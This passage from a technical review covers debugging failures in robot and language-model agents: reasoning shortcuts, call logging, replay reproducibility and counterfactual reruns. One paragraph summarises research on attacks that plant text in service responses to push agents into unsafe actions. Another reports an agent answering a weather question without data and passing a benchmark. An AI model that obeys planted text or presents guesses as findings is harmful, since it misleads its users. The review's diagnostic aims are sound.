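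These results don't transfer directly to most robot programs, because the networks they call were trained beforehand. A segmentation network like SAM3 learned from labeled outlines, so its training didn't adapt it to the grasping code that runs after it. The problem returns if an engineer fine-tunes the detector and the grasping skill together on whether the robot completes its tasks. The detector might then learn to leave out cups that the gripper tends to drop. The program would still contain `detect(image, "cup")`, and a reader trying to explain why the robot avoids those cups would look somewhere other than the detector.

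More faithful modules don't necessarily make a better system. When Subramanian and colleagues tested NLVR2 models on longer programs and new combinations of modules, the least faithful model tended to do best. But when they trained DROP models on questions about maximums and tested them on questions about minimums, extra training on module outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. Faithfulness matters for attribution whether or not it improves performance. If `find` is doing the filtering, an engineer who blames `filter` for a wrong answer will repair the wrong module.

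### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Names can fail to match behavior even without a flexible `count`, when everything after the network is fixed, correct code. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which a network outputs a set of concepts and logical rules turn them into an answer. The training data typically contain the correct answers but no labels for the concepts. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that fits the training answers as well as any other, even though the network has learned the wrong concepts.

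In their driving example, a network takes a photo of the road and outputs two concepts, `pedestrian` and `red_light`, each true or false. The rule is to stop if either is true. Suppose the network has learned the two concepts the wrong way round.

| What is on the road | What the network reports | Car: stop for either | Ambulance in an emergency: stop only for `pedestrian` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | goes | goes |
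| Pedestrian only | `red_light` | stops | **goes** |
| Red light only | `pedestrian` | stops | **stops** |
| Both | both | stops | stops |

The car acts correctly in all four situations, so no amount of training data of this kind would expose the swap. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives at pedestrians because the network mistakes them for red lights. The old and new rules are both correct, so the error is in the network.

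Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting such solutions. Write g for the true situation, α(g) for what the network reports, and β for the rule. A network fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the data.

In the example, the network has to report "neither" for an empty road, because no other report lets the car go. For each of the other three situations, it can give any of the three reports that make the car stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible networks, the intended one and 26 shortcuts. One of the shortcuts reports "red light only" whenever there is any reason to stop.

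If each report can instead depend only on its own concept, so that `pedestrian` can respond to pedestrians but not to traffic lights, there are 16 possible networks, and only the intended one fits all four situations. This protection depends on the data, though. If every pedestrian in the training photos crosses at a red light, a `pedestrian` report that is always false also fits perfectly.

Marconato and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023. They trained three kinds of system to add two handwritten digits, using every possible pair, and kept 30 runs of each that fit the data almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of them had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the systems handle each digit separately, none learned one. When they kept that restriction but trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, one type of system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits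 it reported.

On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Shortcuts account for only part of the low concept score, since a network trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60.3 on concepts.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, concede that nobody knows how common reasoning shortcuts are outside benchmarks, and that shortcuts do no harm when only correct answers in familiar conditions matter. But shortcuts do harm explanations. If the car in the example stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would cite a red light. Shortcuts also weaken formal verification. A verifier could produce a valid proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but this wouldn't guarantee that the car stops for pedestrians if `pedestrian` actually responds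 to red lights.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines when a set of rules leaves no room for shortcuts. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the "or" that treats pedestrians and red lights alike. It also shows that shortcuts can remain even if exchanging any two concept values would be detected, because a longer rotation, with A taken for B, B for C and C for A, can still go undetected.

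In a hybrid agent, readable code is most likely to mislead when the neural networks it calls learned from task success. If a household robot's `is_hot` and `is_full` were networks trained only on whether leaving a cup alone was the right choice, the log could easily record that the robot avoided a cold, full cup because it was hot.

### What readers assume

People who read such programs are likely to take the names at face value. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues attribute this to logic programming, where the programmer writes the logical rules and each symbol's meaning matches its name by construction. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it on readers.

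Function names in an agent's program are also harder to check than those in ordinary code. An engineer who doubts an ordinary function's name can read its body to see what it does, but can't do the same for `detect`, whose body soon leads to a file of trained weights. So misleading names probably do at least as much harm in agent programs as in ordinary code, unless the engineer also tests the function on some photos.

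### What readable code is good for

The names in a program may be wrong, but each one is a specific claim that somebody can check. Subramanian and colleagues could run `find` on test photos and compare its output with experts' answers about where the dogs were, but only because the program calls `find` as a separate step. They couldn't do the same for LXMERT, which goes from images and a sentence to an answer without such a step.

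Qi and colleagues argue that readers can see from a stored program why it does or doesn't transfer to a similar task. One of their programs calculates the total length of some remoras as a percentage of the length of the whale they are attached to. The lengths and the number of remoras are at the top, and the calculation below is identical for all 50 versions of the problem, so readers can see that the program only needs new numbers. They can also see from the code that the Boggle program can't be reused this way, because a new board requires a new search. On the original board, the program returned the wrong word. An agent without a stored program found the right one in 20 tool calls, but it left nothing comparable to inspect.

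The argument is strongest for programs like these, where the important steps are arithmetic or search. It has little bearing on a line of code that sends a question to a model.

Qi and colleagues test even ordinary code rather than relying on reading alone. A program can declare an input at the top and never use it, and one of their programs submitted the same values for every record in a database task. Their system therefore runs each new program on variations of its task and rejects it if the output doesn't change as it should. When the system replayed programs over 30 records per task, it wrote 63.9% of the records correctly with this check and none without it. Like the experts' boxes for `find`, the check compares a part's stated function with what it actually does.

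In the same experiments, at least 87.5% of the wrong entries were in fields that the program got wrong on 80% or more of the records that needed them. Such consistent errors suggest a faulty line of code, which makes the same mistake each time it runs, while a detector's errors usually vary with the photo. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a network that has swapped two concepts is wrong just as consistently.

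### Keeping each callee to its job

The most direct remedy is to train each network the program calls using labels for its own output as well as for the final result. `find` would need labeled boxes, and `pedestrian` would need photos labeled with whether there is a pedestrian. On the real driving scenes, concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2.

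Labels are expensive, and a few may not be enough. In the worst case, according to Marconato and colleagues, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no concept. Foundation models could supply the labels more cheaply, but they sometimes get basic concepts wrong. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes cutting the cost by anchoring each concept with a handful of labeled examples and having the network classify new inputs by their similarity to those examples. This should work when the concepts look clearly different, as handwritten digits do, but street scenes are harder. The 2025 overview lists four remedies that researchers had tried on the driving data, including concept labels and anchoring examples, and none eliminated the problem.

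Someone without labels can still look for signs of shortcuts, for example by training the same system several times and comparing the concepts each copy outputs. If the copies give the same answers but different concepts, at least some of them have learned a shortcut. Matching concepts are weaker evidence that none of them has, since all the copies may have learned the same one.

A second remedy is to narrow what a callee can return. `ask_vlm` in the household robot returns a position in a list or `None`, so it can't return a plan or choose a vase that isn't on the list. Narrow outputs are also easier to check, because an engineer can compare a hundred yes-or-no answers with labeled photos faster than a hundred paragraphs. By default, the language models that write programs seem to call functions with open-ended outputs, judging by how often Qi and colleagues' programs used the unconstrained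 function. A narrow output can still be wrong, as when the network that confuses pedestrians with red lights returns two well-formed Booleans.

The third remedy is to withhold information that a callee doesn't need. This made the simpler versions of `count` more faithful, since a module that doesn't receive the image can't detect dogs in it. Handling the handwritten digits one at a time worked for a similar reason. In the household robot, `grasp` receives the whole photo along with the box, so it can reach for a different cup. If it received only the part of the photo inside the box, it would have no other cup to reach for. A query that asks whether one cup is cracked could also leave out the user's full instruction, so that the model answers only that question instead of trying to solve the whole task.

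Sometimes the called network needs the information that the program withholds. A tight crop around the cup also removes the shelf just above it, so the arm may hit the shelf. Subramanian and colleagues' model lost accuracy when they hid the rest of the sentence from its modules, though training `find` and `filter` in advance recovered some of the loss. Whether withholding information is worthwhile depends on how much the engineer values being able to tell afterwards which part was wrong.

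## Recording calls so that a run can be examined and repeated

The three engineers who disagreed about the spilled tea agreed on what had happened because the robot had kept a complete log, but many logs contain much less. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing collections of failed runs for keeping only what each agent produced and leaving out the inputs and context that developers use when they debug. In a hybrid agent, the natural place to record all of this is the call boundary.

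### What to record at each call

Here is a log of the tea run, with invented file names and version numbers. The kitchen in this version is simulated, so the robot can save its whole state to a file before each call.

```
run 212    program 7c1e    random seed 17

call 1     detect, version 3.2
state      kitchen_01.sav, random stream at position 1204
inputs     photo_01.png, "cup"
output     A  box (212, 140, 298, 260)  score 0.93
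           B  box (402, 151, 470, 249)  score 0.55
code       threshold 0.60: kept A, dropped B

call 2     ask_vlm, version 2026-10-14
state      kitchen_02.sav, random stream at position 1207
inputs     photo_01_marked.png (A drawn as box 1),
           "Which cup is safe to lift?"
output     "Box 1"
code       choice = 0, took the else branch

call 3     grasp, version 1.8
state      kitchen_03.sav, random stream at position 1391
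inputs     photo_01.png, box A
output     true
code       said "Done."
```

A is the full cup and B is the empty mug. Leaving out any one field would hide something:

| Missing field | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs | Without the marked photo, the model seems to have preferred a full cup to an empty mug. It was only offered the full cup. |
| Raw output with scores | If the log holds only the filtered list, the detector seems to have missed the mug completely. |
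| Version of the callee | If a newer detector scores the mug 0.70, running it on the same photo doesn't reproduce the error, and nobody can tell why. |
| Threshold in force | If someone has since lowered the threshold to 0.50, the current code would have kept the mug, so the single box in the second photo makes no sense. |
| Branch taken | Here a choice of 0 implies the branch. In the spill-wiping program with its backup searches, an outline of the spill doesn't reveal which search found it. |
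| State of the environment | Nobody can return to the moment before the grasp and try a slower lift. |
| Position in the random stream | The grasping skill may try a different grip in a rerun, and the tea may stay in the cup. |

The log also records the model's text separately from the list position that code inside `ask_vlm` derived from it. The boxes on the photo are numbered from 1 and Python lists are indexed from 0, so the conversion is easy to get wrong. If the model answered "Box 1" and `choice` came out as 1, the error would be in the code, but a log with only the final number would make it look like the model's mistake.

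A robot in a real kitchen can save its photos, joint angles and force readings, but loading those files cannot return the tea to its earlier state. An engineer can still rerun the detector on the saved photo, since that call needs nothing else from the kitchen. The grasp cannot be repeated from the files alone, because it acts on the physical objects.

### Reports per episode, per motion and per skill

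A complete log is usually too long to read, so someone has to choose how to summarize it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, tested how this choice affects repairs. A coding agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote a program for a simulated robot. The program could call functions that included SAM3, an object detector and a vision-language model. In each of up to five rounds, the program ran on four training layouts of a task, and the agent received a written report and edited the program. The researchers chose the version that did best on five other layouts and measured its success on ten more. The agent received no results from either set.

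They compared three ways of dividing up the same kind of run. A per-episode report compares the scene at the start and end. A per-motion report has an entry for each movement of the arm or gripper. A per-skill report has an entry for each named step of the program, including steps that only look at the scene, and gives what the step returned and what changed around it. All three include any error messages. For each task, the agents started from the same initial programs whichever report they received.

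| Success on unseen layouts (%) | All tasks | Tool Hanging | Syringe Packing | Gear Meshing | USB-C Insertion | Cable Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial program | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Per-episode reports | 25 | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Per-motion reports | 36 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-skill reports | 52 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 |

In Tool Hanging, the robot has to hang a wrench on a hook by its ring. With per-episode reports, the agent repeatedly blamed the final reach toward the hook and rewrote that part of the program. But the wrench missed because an earlier step had estimated the ring's position incorrectly. Per-skill reports include what each step returned, so the agent could find the wrong estimate in them.

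Per-motion reports contain more entries about movement but none for steps that move nothing, so they never include the output of a perception call. The agent can infer a bad estimate only from the arm going to the wrong place, which may be why these reports did better than per-episode reports on this task but only half as well as per-skill reports.

In Syringe Packing, by contrast, per-episode reports did better, reaching 90% compared with 50% for per-skill reports. The robot has to drop syringes through a hole in the top of a box, and a syringe lying across the hole at the end already shows what needs fixing. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers scored some of the per-skill runs by an earlier rule that counted an episode as one trial instead of counting its two syringes separately.

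The results for single tasks are also noisy. In the same study's comparison of coding models, the standard deviation between runs on Tool Hanging was as high as 43 percentage points. The gap between 80% and 70% on Gear Meshing could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 7% and 90% on Tool Hanging is much harder to explain that way.

Across eight kinds of report that Chen and colleagues tried, longer reports didn't reliably lead to more success (the rank correlation was only 0.24). How the reports described positions mattered more. When per-skill reports gave positions only in room coordinates, the agent's success rate on Tool Hanging was 25%. It was 63% when they also gave positions relative to the objects, and 90% when they named parts such as the ring. In one run the gripper closed 123 millimeters from the wrench's center, and only the last kind of report added that this was 48 millimeters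 from the ring. The agent could in principle have worked out the relative positions from the room coordinates, but it often failed to.

The experiment measures repairs rather than diagnoses, and an edit can work even if the agent was wrong about the cause. But there is some direct evidence about diagnosis, since agents with finer-grained and per-skill reports traced failures back to earlier steps before editing.

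### Where a failure shows and where it began

Chen and colleagues also sorted failures into ten categories, including perception, planning and placement. They warn that a category marks where a failure becomes observable, which can be several steps after the decision that caused it.

In their own figures for Tool Hanging, for example, perception accounts for just 1% of the final programs' failures, even though a wrong estimate of the ring caused the misses described above. Under their rules, a failure counts as perception only if a perception step raises an error, as when SAM3 can't find the ring. If the step returns a wrong position without an error, the failure goes into a later category, such as planning (45%) or placement (36%). An engineer who read the 1% as the share of failures that perception caused would probably not try to improve the ring estimate.

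In another 7% of failures across all five tasks, the program checked its own progress and ended the run as a failure. The runs on unseen layouts stored no trace, so the researchers couldn't tell which check had fired. Recording the branch the program took would have been enough to identify the check.

### Restoring a run and continuing it

Once the state of the kitchen has been recorded, an engineer can replay the run by restoring a recorded state and letting the agent continue from it. The next section uses replay to see the effect of changing one call's output. Before changing anything, the engineer should check that the run repeats when nothing is changed.

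Restoring a snapshot may not reproduce the original run, even if the saved state looks perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a benchmark in which agents call software tools that fail at random. They set the failure rate to 5% or 20% per call and replaced the agent with a fixed script, so that no neural network could add variation. They took snapshots at 24 points and restored each one five times. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, confirmed that the copies were identical.

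The five copies of each snapshot then behaved identically in all 24 cases. But they differed from the live run in 9 of 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the higher one.

The snapshots had left out the position of the random stream. A computer usually gets its "random" numbers from a formula that produces a fixed sequence for each starting value, or seed, and each draw takes the next number in the sequence. Suppose the sequence begins 0.71, 0.32, 0.02, and a tool fails whenever its number is below 0.05. The live run makes two calls before the snapshot, using 0.71 and 0.32, so its next call gets 0.02 and fails. A copy restored into a new process with the same seed starts again at 0.71, so its next call succeeds. Every copy starts at the same wrong place, so comparing copies with one another can't reveal the problem.

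When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the stream's position along with everything else, all 24 cases matched the live run at both failure rates.

An engineer testing the household robot could make the same mistake. Suppose the grasping skill uses random numbers to choose a grip. In the live run, the robot gripped the full cup badly and tipped it, but in every restored copy it happens to grip the cup well. If the engineer also reworded the question to the vision-language model in those copies, the new wording would seem to have prevented the spill, even though the robot still picked up the full cup.

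Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to publish a replay certificate, a measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. The reference must be a separate execution, either the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning. The rebuilt state also matched in 24 of 24 cases. They examined earlier work that changes a run partway through, including CausalFlow, the debugging method that scores steps by correcting them, and found no such measurement.

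Comparing only final results can miss differences between a run and its replay. In this experiment the final grade never differed, because the script retried failed tool calls until they worked. A check of grades alone would therefore have reported perfect replay. The experiment included no neural networks, so it doesn't show how often a missing stream position would change the behavior of an agent that uses them.

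A snapshot can also miss data that the software holds in memory. When the same researchers restored a database file in a second benchmark, the software at first kept using its in-memory copy and showed no error message. They noticed only because they had compared the restored data with the original.

### When runs don't have to match exactly

A claim about one run, such as "this spill would not have happened if the mug had scored 0.65," requires exact replay. For a claim about rates, such as "a threshold of 0.50 halves the number of spills," restored runs can differ from the live one as long as their spill rate matches that of ordinary runs to within a margin the engineer chose beforehand.

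Another of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests suggests how this could look. Without fixed seeds, two live runs differed from each other in 13 and 18 of 24 cases at the two failure rates, while restored runs differed from the live run in 11 and 19. Restoring the state added no obvious variation, although similar counts don't prove that the distributions are equal.

This approach requires more runs. If the robot spills 40% of the time, the difference in spill rate between two groups of 50 runs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 2.5 points takes nearly 800 runs per group, which is feasible in a simulator but much harder in a real kitchen.

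### Model calls that give a different answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model takes the most probable word every time, which ought to make its answers repeatable.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains why hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, often give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware carries out the sums. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one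 the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting at all.

Shah found that a model replays exactly when it runs on the engineer's own computer and handles one request at a time with a fixed seed, which avoids the batching problem. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model at a temperature of 1, with the same seed, and none of four repeated answers matched the original. A model server they controlled reproduced 34 of 34 answers. They couldn't rule out that the hosted service had ignored the seed. Its responses also contained no identifier for the exact system that had produced them, so an engineer who relies on such a service can't fill in the "version" field of the log with much confidence.

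The practical solution is to record the model's answer and play it back instead of calling the model again. The ordinary code around the call can then run exactly as before. In the tea run, the engineer could step through the program as often as needed with "Box 1" as the answer.

Playback works only while the inputs stay the same. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 0.50, the photo has two numbered boxes, and the recorded answer, "Box 1", was given for a different picture. The engineer has to call the model again, preferably many times, and compare how often it picks each cup. Recordings soon stop being usable once answers start to change. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran hosted episodes, 52 of 56 calls no longer followed the recorded path, which left about one comparable call per episode.

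### Why reading a log is not attribution

An engineer with a complete log can ask a language model which step went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents, with each log annotated to show the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

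Judges have improved since then. A later method, which had a 2025 model repeatedly reconsider its verdict, found the right step in 52% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 28% of those from hand-built ones. *AgenTracer* (2026) describes a small model trained for this job that outperformed much larger general-purpose models from 2025 by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Current models may do better. These logs come from agents that mostly exchange text, so the figures don't transfer directly to a robot program with a detector and a gripper.

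Better models won't remove the underlying difficulty, though. The decisive step is defined as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, but a log records only the run that failed. Even a very good judge therefore has to guess how the corrected run would have gone. In the tea run, it would have to predict how a vision-language model would answer if shown both cups, which an engineer could find out by querying the model.

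Errors in a log may also have little to do with the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite MAST, a catalogue of failure types based on 150 runs, which notes that verification failures are common in successful runs too. If a program never checks its grasp, someone who reads only the failed runs will find the check missing each time and may mistake this for the cause.

Counts across thousands of logs can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analyzed a set of attacks that used planted text to make agents do something unsafe. In about 85% of the unsafe runs, the text had arrived in a response from an online service. About 85% of the tasks in the analysis delivered the text that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behavior, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of service responses from that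 of local files. Similarly, an engineer who finds a detector call in 90% of failed robot runs should first check what share of successful runs contain one.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) gets its labels by experiment instead. Its pipeline exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, injects one error, and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the runs that the error caused to fail. It contains 12,326 failed runs, each with a known cause, including some with images and video. The labels don't depend on anyone's reading of a transcript, though injected errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

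### Adding another network to diagnose the first ones

Ordinary logs can miss problems that a neural judge can help detect. A program can record that `grasp` returned true, but not that the cup is tilting, unless some function measures the tilt. *HyCodePolicy* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to examine simulated robot runs. The system saves camera images after operations that visibly change the scene, and labels each image with the time and program step. The model judges from the images whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If not, it identifies when the run went wrong and suggests a cause, such as a logic error or a failed movement. A language model then uses this diagnosis and the ordinary logs to repair the program.

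On ten tasks, programs written in one attempt succeeded 47.4% of the time. Repairs based on ordinary logs raised this to 60.4%, and adding the vision-language model as a judge raised it to 63.9%. With a redesigned set of robot functions, the corresponding figures were 62.1%, 66.7% and 71.3%. The judge added 3.5 points with the first set of functions and 4.6 with the second, but most of the improvement with the first set came from the logs.

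These figures are again success rates after repair, so they don't measure how often the judge identified the right cause. Photos of the tea run would show an arm, a tilted cup and a puddle, but not the 0.55 or the line that discarded the mug, so a judge that relied on them might well attribute the failure to the grasp. The judge is also a network and can be wrong, so the engineer should log its inputs, output and version as for any other call, and treat its diagnosis as a suggestion about which call to test first.

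## Replacing one call's output and running the episode again

An engineer who suspects one call in a failed run can restart the run from just before that call, substitute a different output and see how the run ends. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank this evidence above signs of partial progress and records of which outputs later steps used. Such records are weaker because a later step can use an output even when the outcome doesn't depend on it.

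### The procedure

1. Choose the call, the replacement output and the outcome that will count as success.
2. Restore the state recorded just before the call, and check that the run repeats if nothing changes.
3. As a control, give the program the original output and let it run on 20 times, with a different random seed each time.
4. Restore the state again, give the program the replacement output and let it run on with the same 20 seeds. The code stays the same. Any later call whose inputs have changed has to run again.
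5. Subtract the success rate of the control runs from the success rate of the runs with the replacement.

Replacing a call's output requires a control that reruns the episode with the original output, because some failed runs succeed when repeated without any change. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, collected failed runs of simulated office agents that handle refunds and product recalls, and kept only failures that tended to recur. When they went back to a random step in these runs and repeated the agent's original action, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded. Without a control, a replacement that made no difference would have seemed to fix the failure in about that share of reruns.

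Reruns shouldn't overwrite the original run, which is still evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing each rerun as a separate branch and noting which event it replaces.

Here are invented results for the household robot's tea run, with 20 runs per row. The mug's score was 0.55, just below the threshold of 0.60, so the vision-language model's input included only the full cup.

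| What the engineer changes | Tea spilled | Empty mug lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 16 | 0 |
| Detector's score for the mug, from 0.55 to 0.65 | 1 | 19 |
| Model's answer, from "Box 1" to "none" | 0 | 0 |
| Output of `grasp`, from true to false | 16 | 0 |
| `grasp` itself, exchanged for a slower skill | 5 | 0 |
| Threshold in the code, from 0.60 to 0.50 | 1 | 19 |

Changing the model's answer to "none" prevents every spill, but the person who wanted a cup doesn't get one. Whether this change counts as a rescue depends on the outcome chosen in step 1 of the procedure.

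Changing the output of `grasp` only changes what the robot says at the end, because the arm has already moved by the time the skill returns true or false. To test a controller, the engineer has to replace the skill itself.

The last row shows the reverse procedure. The engineer restores the state just after the detector's call, keeps the detector's output, edits the branch that follows and lets the model answer again. If the engineer played back the model's recorded answer, "Box 1", instead, the robot would lift the full cup as before and the edit would look useless.

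The rows for the score and the threshold are identical because both changes keep the mug on the list, so more reruns would never distinguish them. To choose between a new threshold and a better detector, the engineer has to check other photos to see, for example, how many sugar bowls a threshold of 0.50 lets through.

### What to put in place of the output

| Replacement | Question it answers | In the tea run |
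|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Would a perfect callee have saved the run? | The simulator's own list of cups |
| Fresh sample from the same callee | Was this bad luck? | The same question to the same model, 20 more times |
| Null or random output | Does the program use the answer at all? | An empty list, or a box picked at random |
| Another model's output | Would a different callee have done better here? | A newer detector's list for the same photo |

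A fresh sample is informative only if the called network's output varies for the same input. The detector gives the mug 0.55 every time it gets the same photo, so running it again can't show whether 0.55 was a mistake.

When an agent calls language models, the outcome can depend heavily on chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs by teams of language-model agents on web tasks and reran each one three times with the same settings. In 39 cases, at least one rerun failed. A single failure followed by a single success is therefore weak evidence that the change made between them caused the success.

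A rerun can succeed by luck while the original fault remains. In one of Luan and colleagues' tasks, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the pages they retrieved didn't contain the data. On a complete rerun, the system said it had relied on general weather patterns and answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted.

Replacing a call's output with a null output tests whether the call contributed anything. Liu and Li define an event's contribution as the run's usefulness minus its usefulness when something neutral replaces the event. The choice of neutral replacement can decide the result. The tea run has only one box, so a box picked at random is always Box 1, and the model's answer seems not to matter. Replacing the answer with "none" sends the program into the fallback branch, which changes the rest of the run.

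Another model can replace one answer or take over the rest of the run, which is a much bigger change. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured what goes wrong when a different model finishes the run. They gave each failed run of a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed set of one-step corrections and used reruns to pick the most helpful one. In a simulated household, the small agent's success rate was 25 percentage points lower with corrections picked using reruns by the larger Qwen2.5-14B than with corrections picked using its own reruns.

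In one run, the small agent benefited most from going to the fridge at the first step. The larger model already succeeded from there without help, so its reruns pointed to step 20 instead. A fine-tuned version of the small agent was an even worse substitute for the original, which lost 55 to 60 points as a result. A robot engineer who restores last month's failure may be making the same mistake by letting this month's grasping skill finish the run.

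### Correcting one capability of a navigation agent

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use correct outputs to attribute failures automatically. Their tool, CanTest, tests agents that navigate simulated homes by following written instructions, such as to take a towel from the bathroom and put it on a table in the bedroom. A language model writes the instructions, then varies the ones that expose failures to find more failures. An agent fails if it stops too far from its target or takes too many steps.

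CanTest divides each agent into four capabilities and has an oracle for each:

| Capability | Agent's output | Source of the expected output | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Labels and boxes for the objects in view | RAM, a neural network that labels images | Difference between the labels, scored by a language model, minus the overlap of the boxes |
| Memory | Description of what it has seen so far | The expected labels for earlier views | 1 minus the similarity, scored by a language model |
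| Planning | Route to the target | A route finder with the complete map | 1 minus the similarity of the two routes |
| Decision | Next movement | The agent's own previous plan | Whether the two movements differ |

When an agent fails, the oracles first list every error they detect, each as a pair (C, t) of a capability and a time step. CanTest then runs a flip test on each pair. It keeps everything before step t, replaces capability C's output at step t with the oracle's, and lets the agent continue:

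δ(C, t) = 1 if the original run failed and the corrected run succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

An error with δ = 1 is "failure-inducing". Several errors may qualify, in which case CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest one. (The formula doesn't settle what happens if perception and planning both qualify at the same step.)

Chen and colleagues tested three agents, ApexNav, MGDM and Mem2Ego. CanTest found 23% to 34% more failures than the best of three other ways of generating tests. The researchers then repaired the failures by replacing the outputs of the capability that CanTest had blamed. These are the shares of failures that this repaired:

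| Agent | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 84.35% | 81.30% | 87.05% | 95.13% |
| MGDM | 83.53% | 82.35% | 86.41% | 94.90% |
| Mem2Ego | 85.83% | 83.64% | 89.71% | 96.69% |

The high rates don't show that the oracles are accurate, although Chen and colleagues take them as evidence that they are. CanTest attributes a failure to a capability only after the same oracle's output has already rescued the run, so repairing those failures with that oracle should work nearly every time, even if the attribution is wrong. If anything, the rates measure how reliably a rescue repeats, and in 3% to 19% of cases it didn't. There is also no control figure for how many of the failed runs would have succeeded if rerun with the agent's own outputs.

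A more convincing check would use failures with known causes. Someone could corrupt a working agent's perception in some runs and its route planning in others, then count how often CanTest identifies the corrupted component.

The perception oracle, RAM, is itself a neural network. If the agent and RAM both miss a green door, their outputs agree, so CanTest detects no perception error and never runs a flip test on it. CanTest may then attribute the failure to the planner, even though the planner's route would have been sensible if the door hadn't existed. Memory has the same problem because its oracle relies on the same kind of labels. It matters less when RAM is wrong and the agent is right, because replacing a correct label with a wrong one will rarely make a failed run succeed.

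Correcting a single step can also miss persistent errors. If the agent misreads the door in every frame, correcting one frame may achieve little, whereas correcting one route can take the agent all the way to the target. CanTest still attributed more failures to perception than to any other capability for both ApexNav and MGDM, so it can't be missing all such errors. But its counts don't show how often each type of failure naturally occurs, because CanTest steers its search toward capabilities with fewer failures so far.

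Another way to attribute failures requires no reruns. *NovaPlan* (2026) describes a robot system with a chain of separate modules and assigns each failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage can't reliably use. The highest failure rates were 20.0% for tracking objects in 3D and 12.9% for estimating depth. This method works even when nobody can restore the scene, but it doesn't show that a better depth estimate would have completed the task.

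### Redrawing a step

Causal Agent Replay, the tool described by Shah, relies mainly on fresh samples. It treats a run as a series of steps in which a language model picks an action and a tool returns a result. The user can make five kinds of change at any step:

- draw the model's action again from the same model
- force a particular action
- replace the tool's result
- edit the history that the model reads
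- exchange the model for another one from that step on

The agent then continues the episode many times, and the tool reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. For instance, raising the mug's score to 0.65 would replace a tool result. Shah bases the attribution on redrawing the action, which changes only the random sample.

Redrawing an early step also redraws all the agent's later choices. Suppose the household robot asks the model for a polite greeting, then asks which of two cups is safe to lift. The model picks the full cup 40% of the time, and in this version of the kitchen the full cup always spills. In the live run, the model picked the full cup and it spilled.

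| Step redrawn | Share of reruns that spill | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 40% | 60 points |
| Choice of cup | 40% | 60 points |
| Grasp, with the full cup already chosen | 100% | 0 points |

The greeting has no influence, but by these figures it appears to matter as much as the choice of cup, because every rerun that starts at the greeting gives the model another chance to choose the empty cup.

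Something similar probably happened in one of Canale and Soulis's runs, where an agent failed because its email to a customer at step 43 was missing or incomplete. When they repeated the original email and let the agent finish, 1 of 5 reruns succeeded. When they repeated the original refund at step 42, 3 of 5 did, presumably because the agent then wrote a new email. But five reruns is very few, and none of the five from step 34 succeeded.

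Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, that step is the choice of cup, the last point at which a new draw can still save the run.

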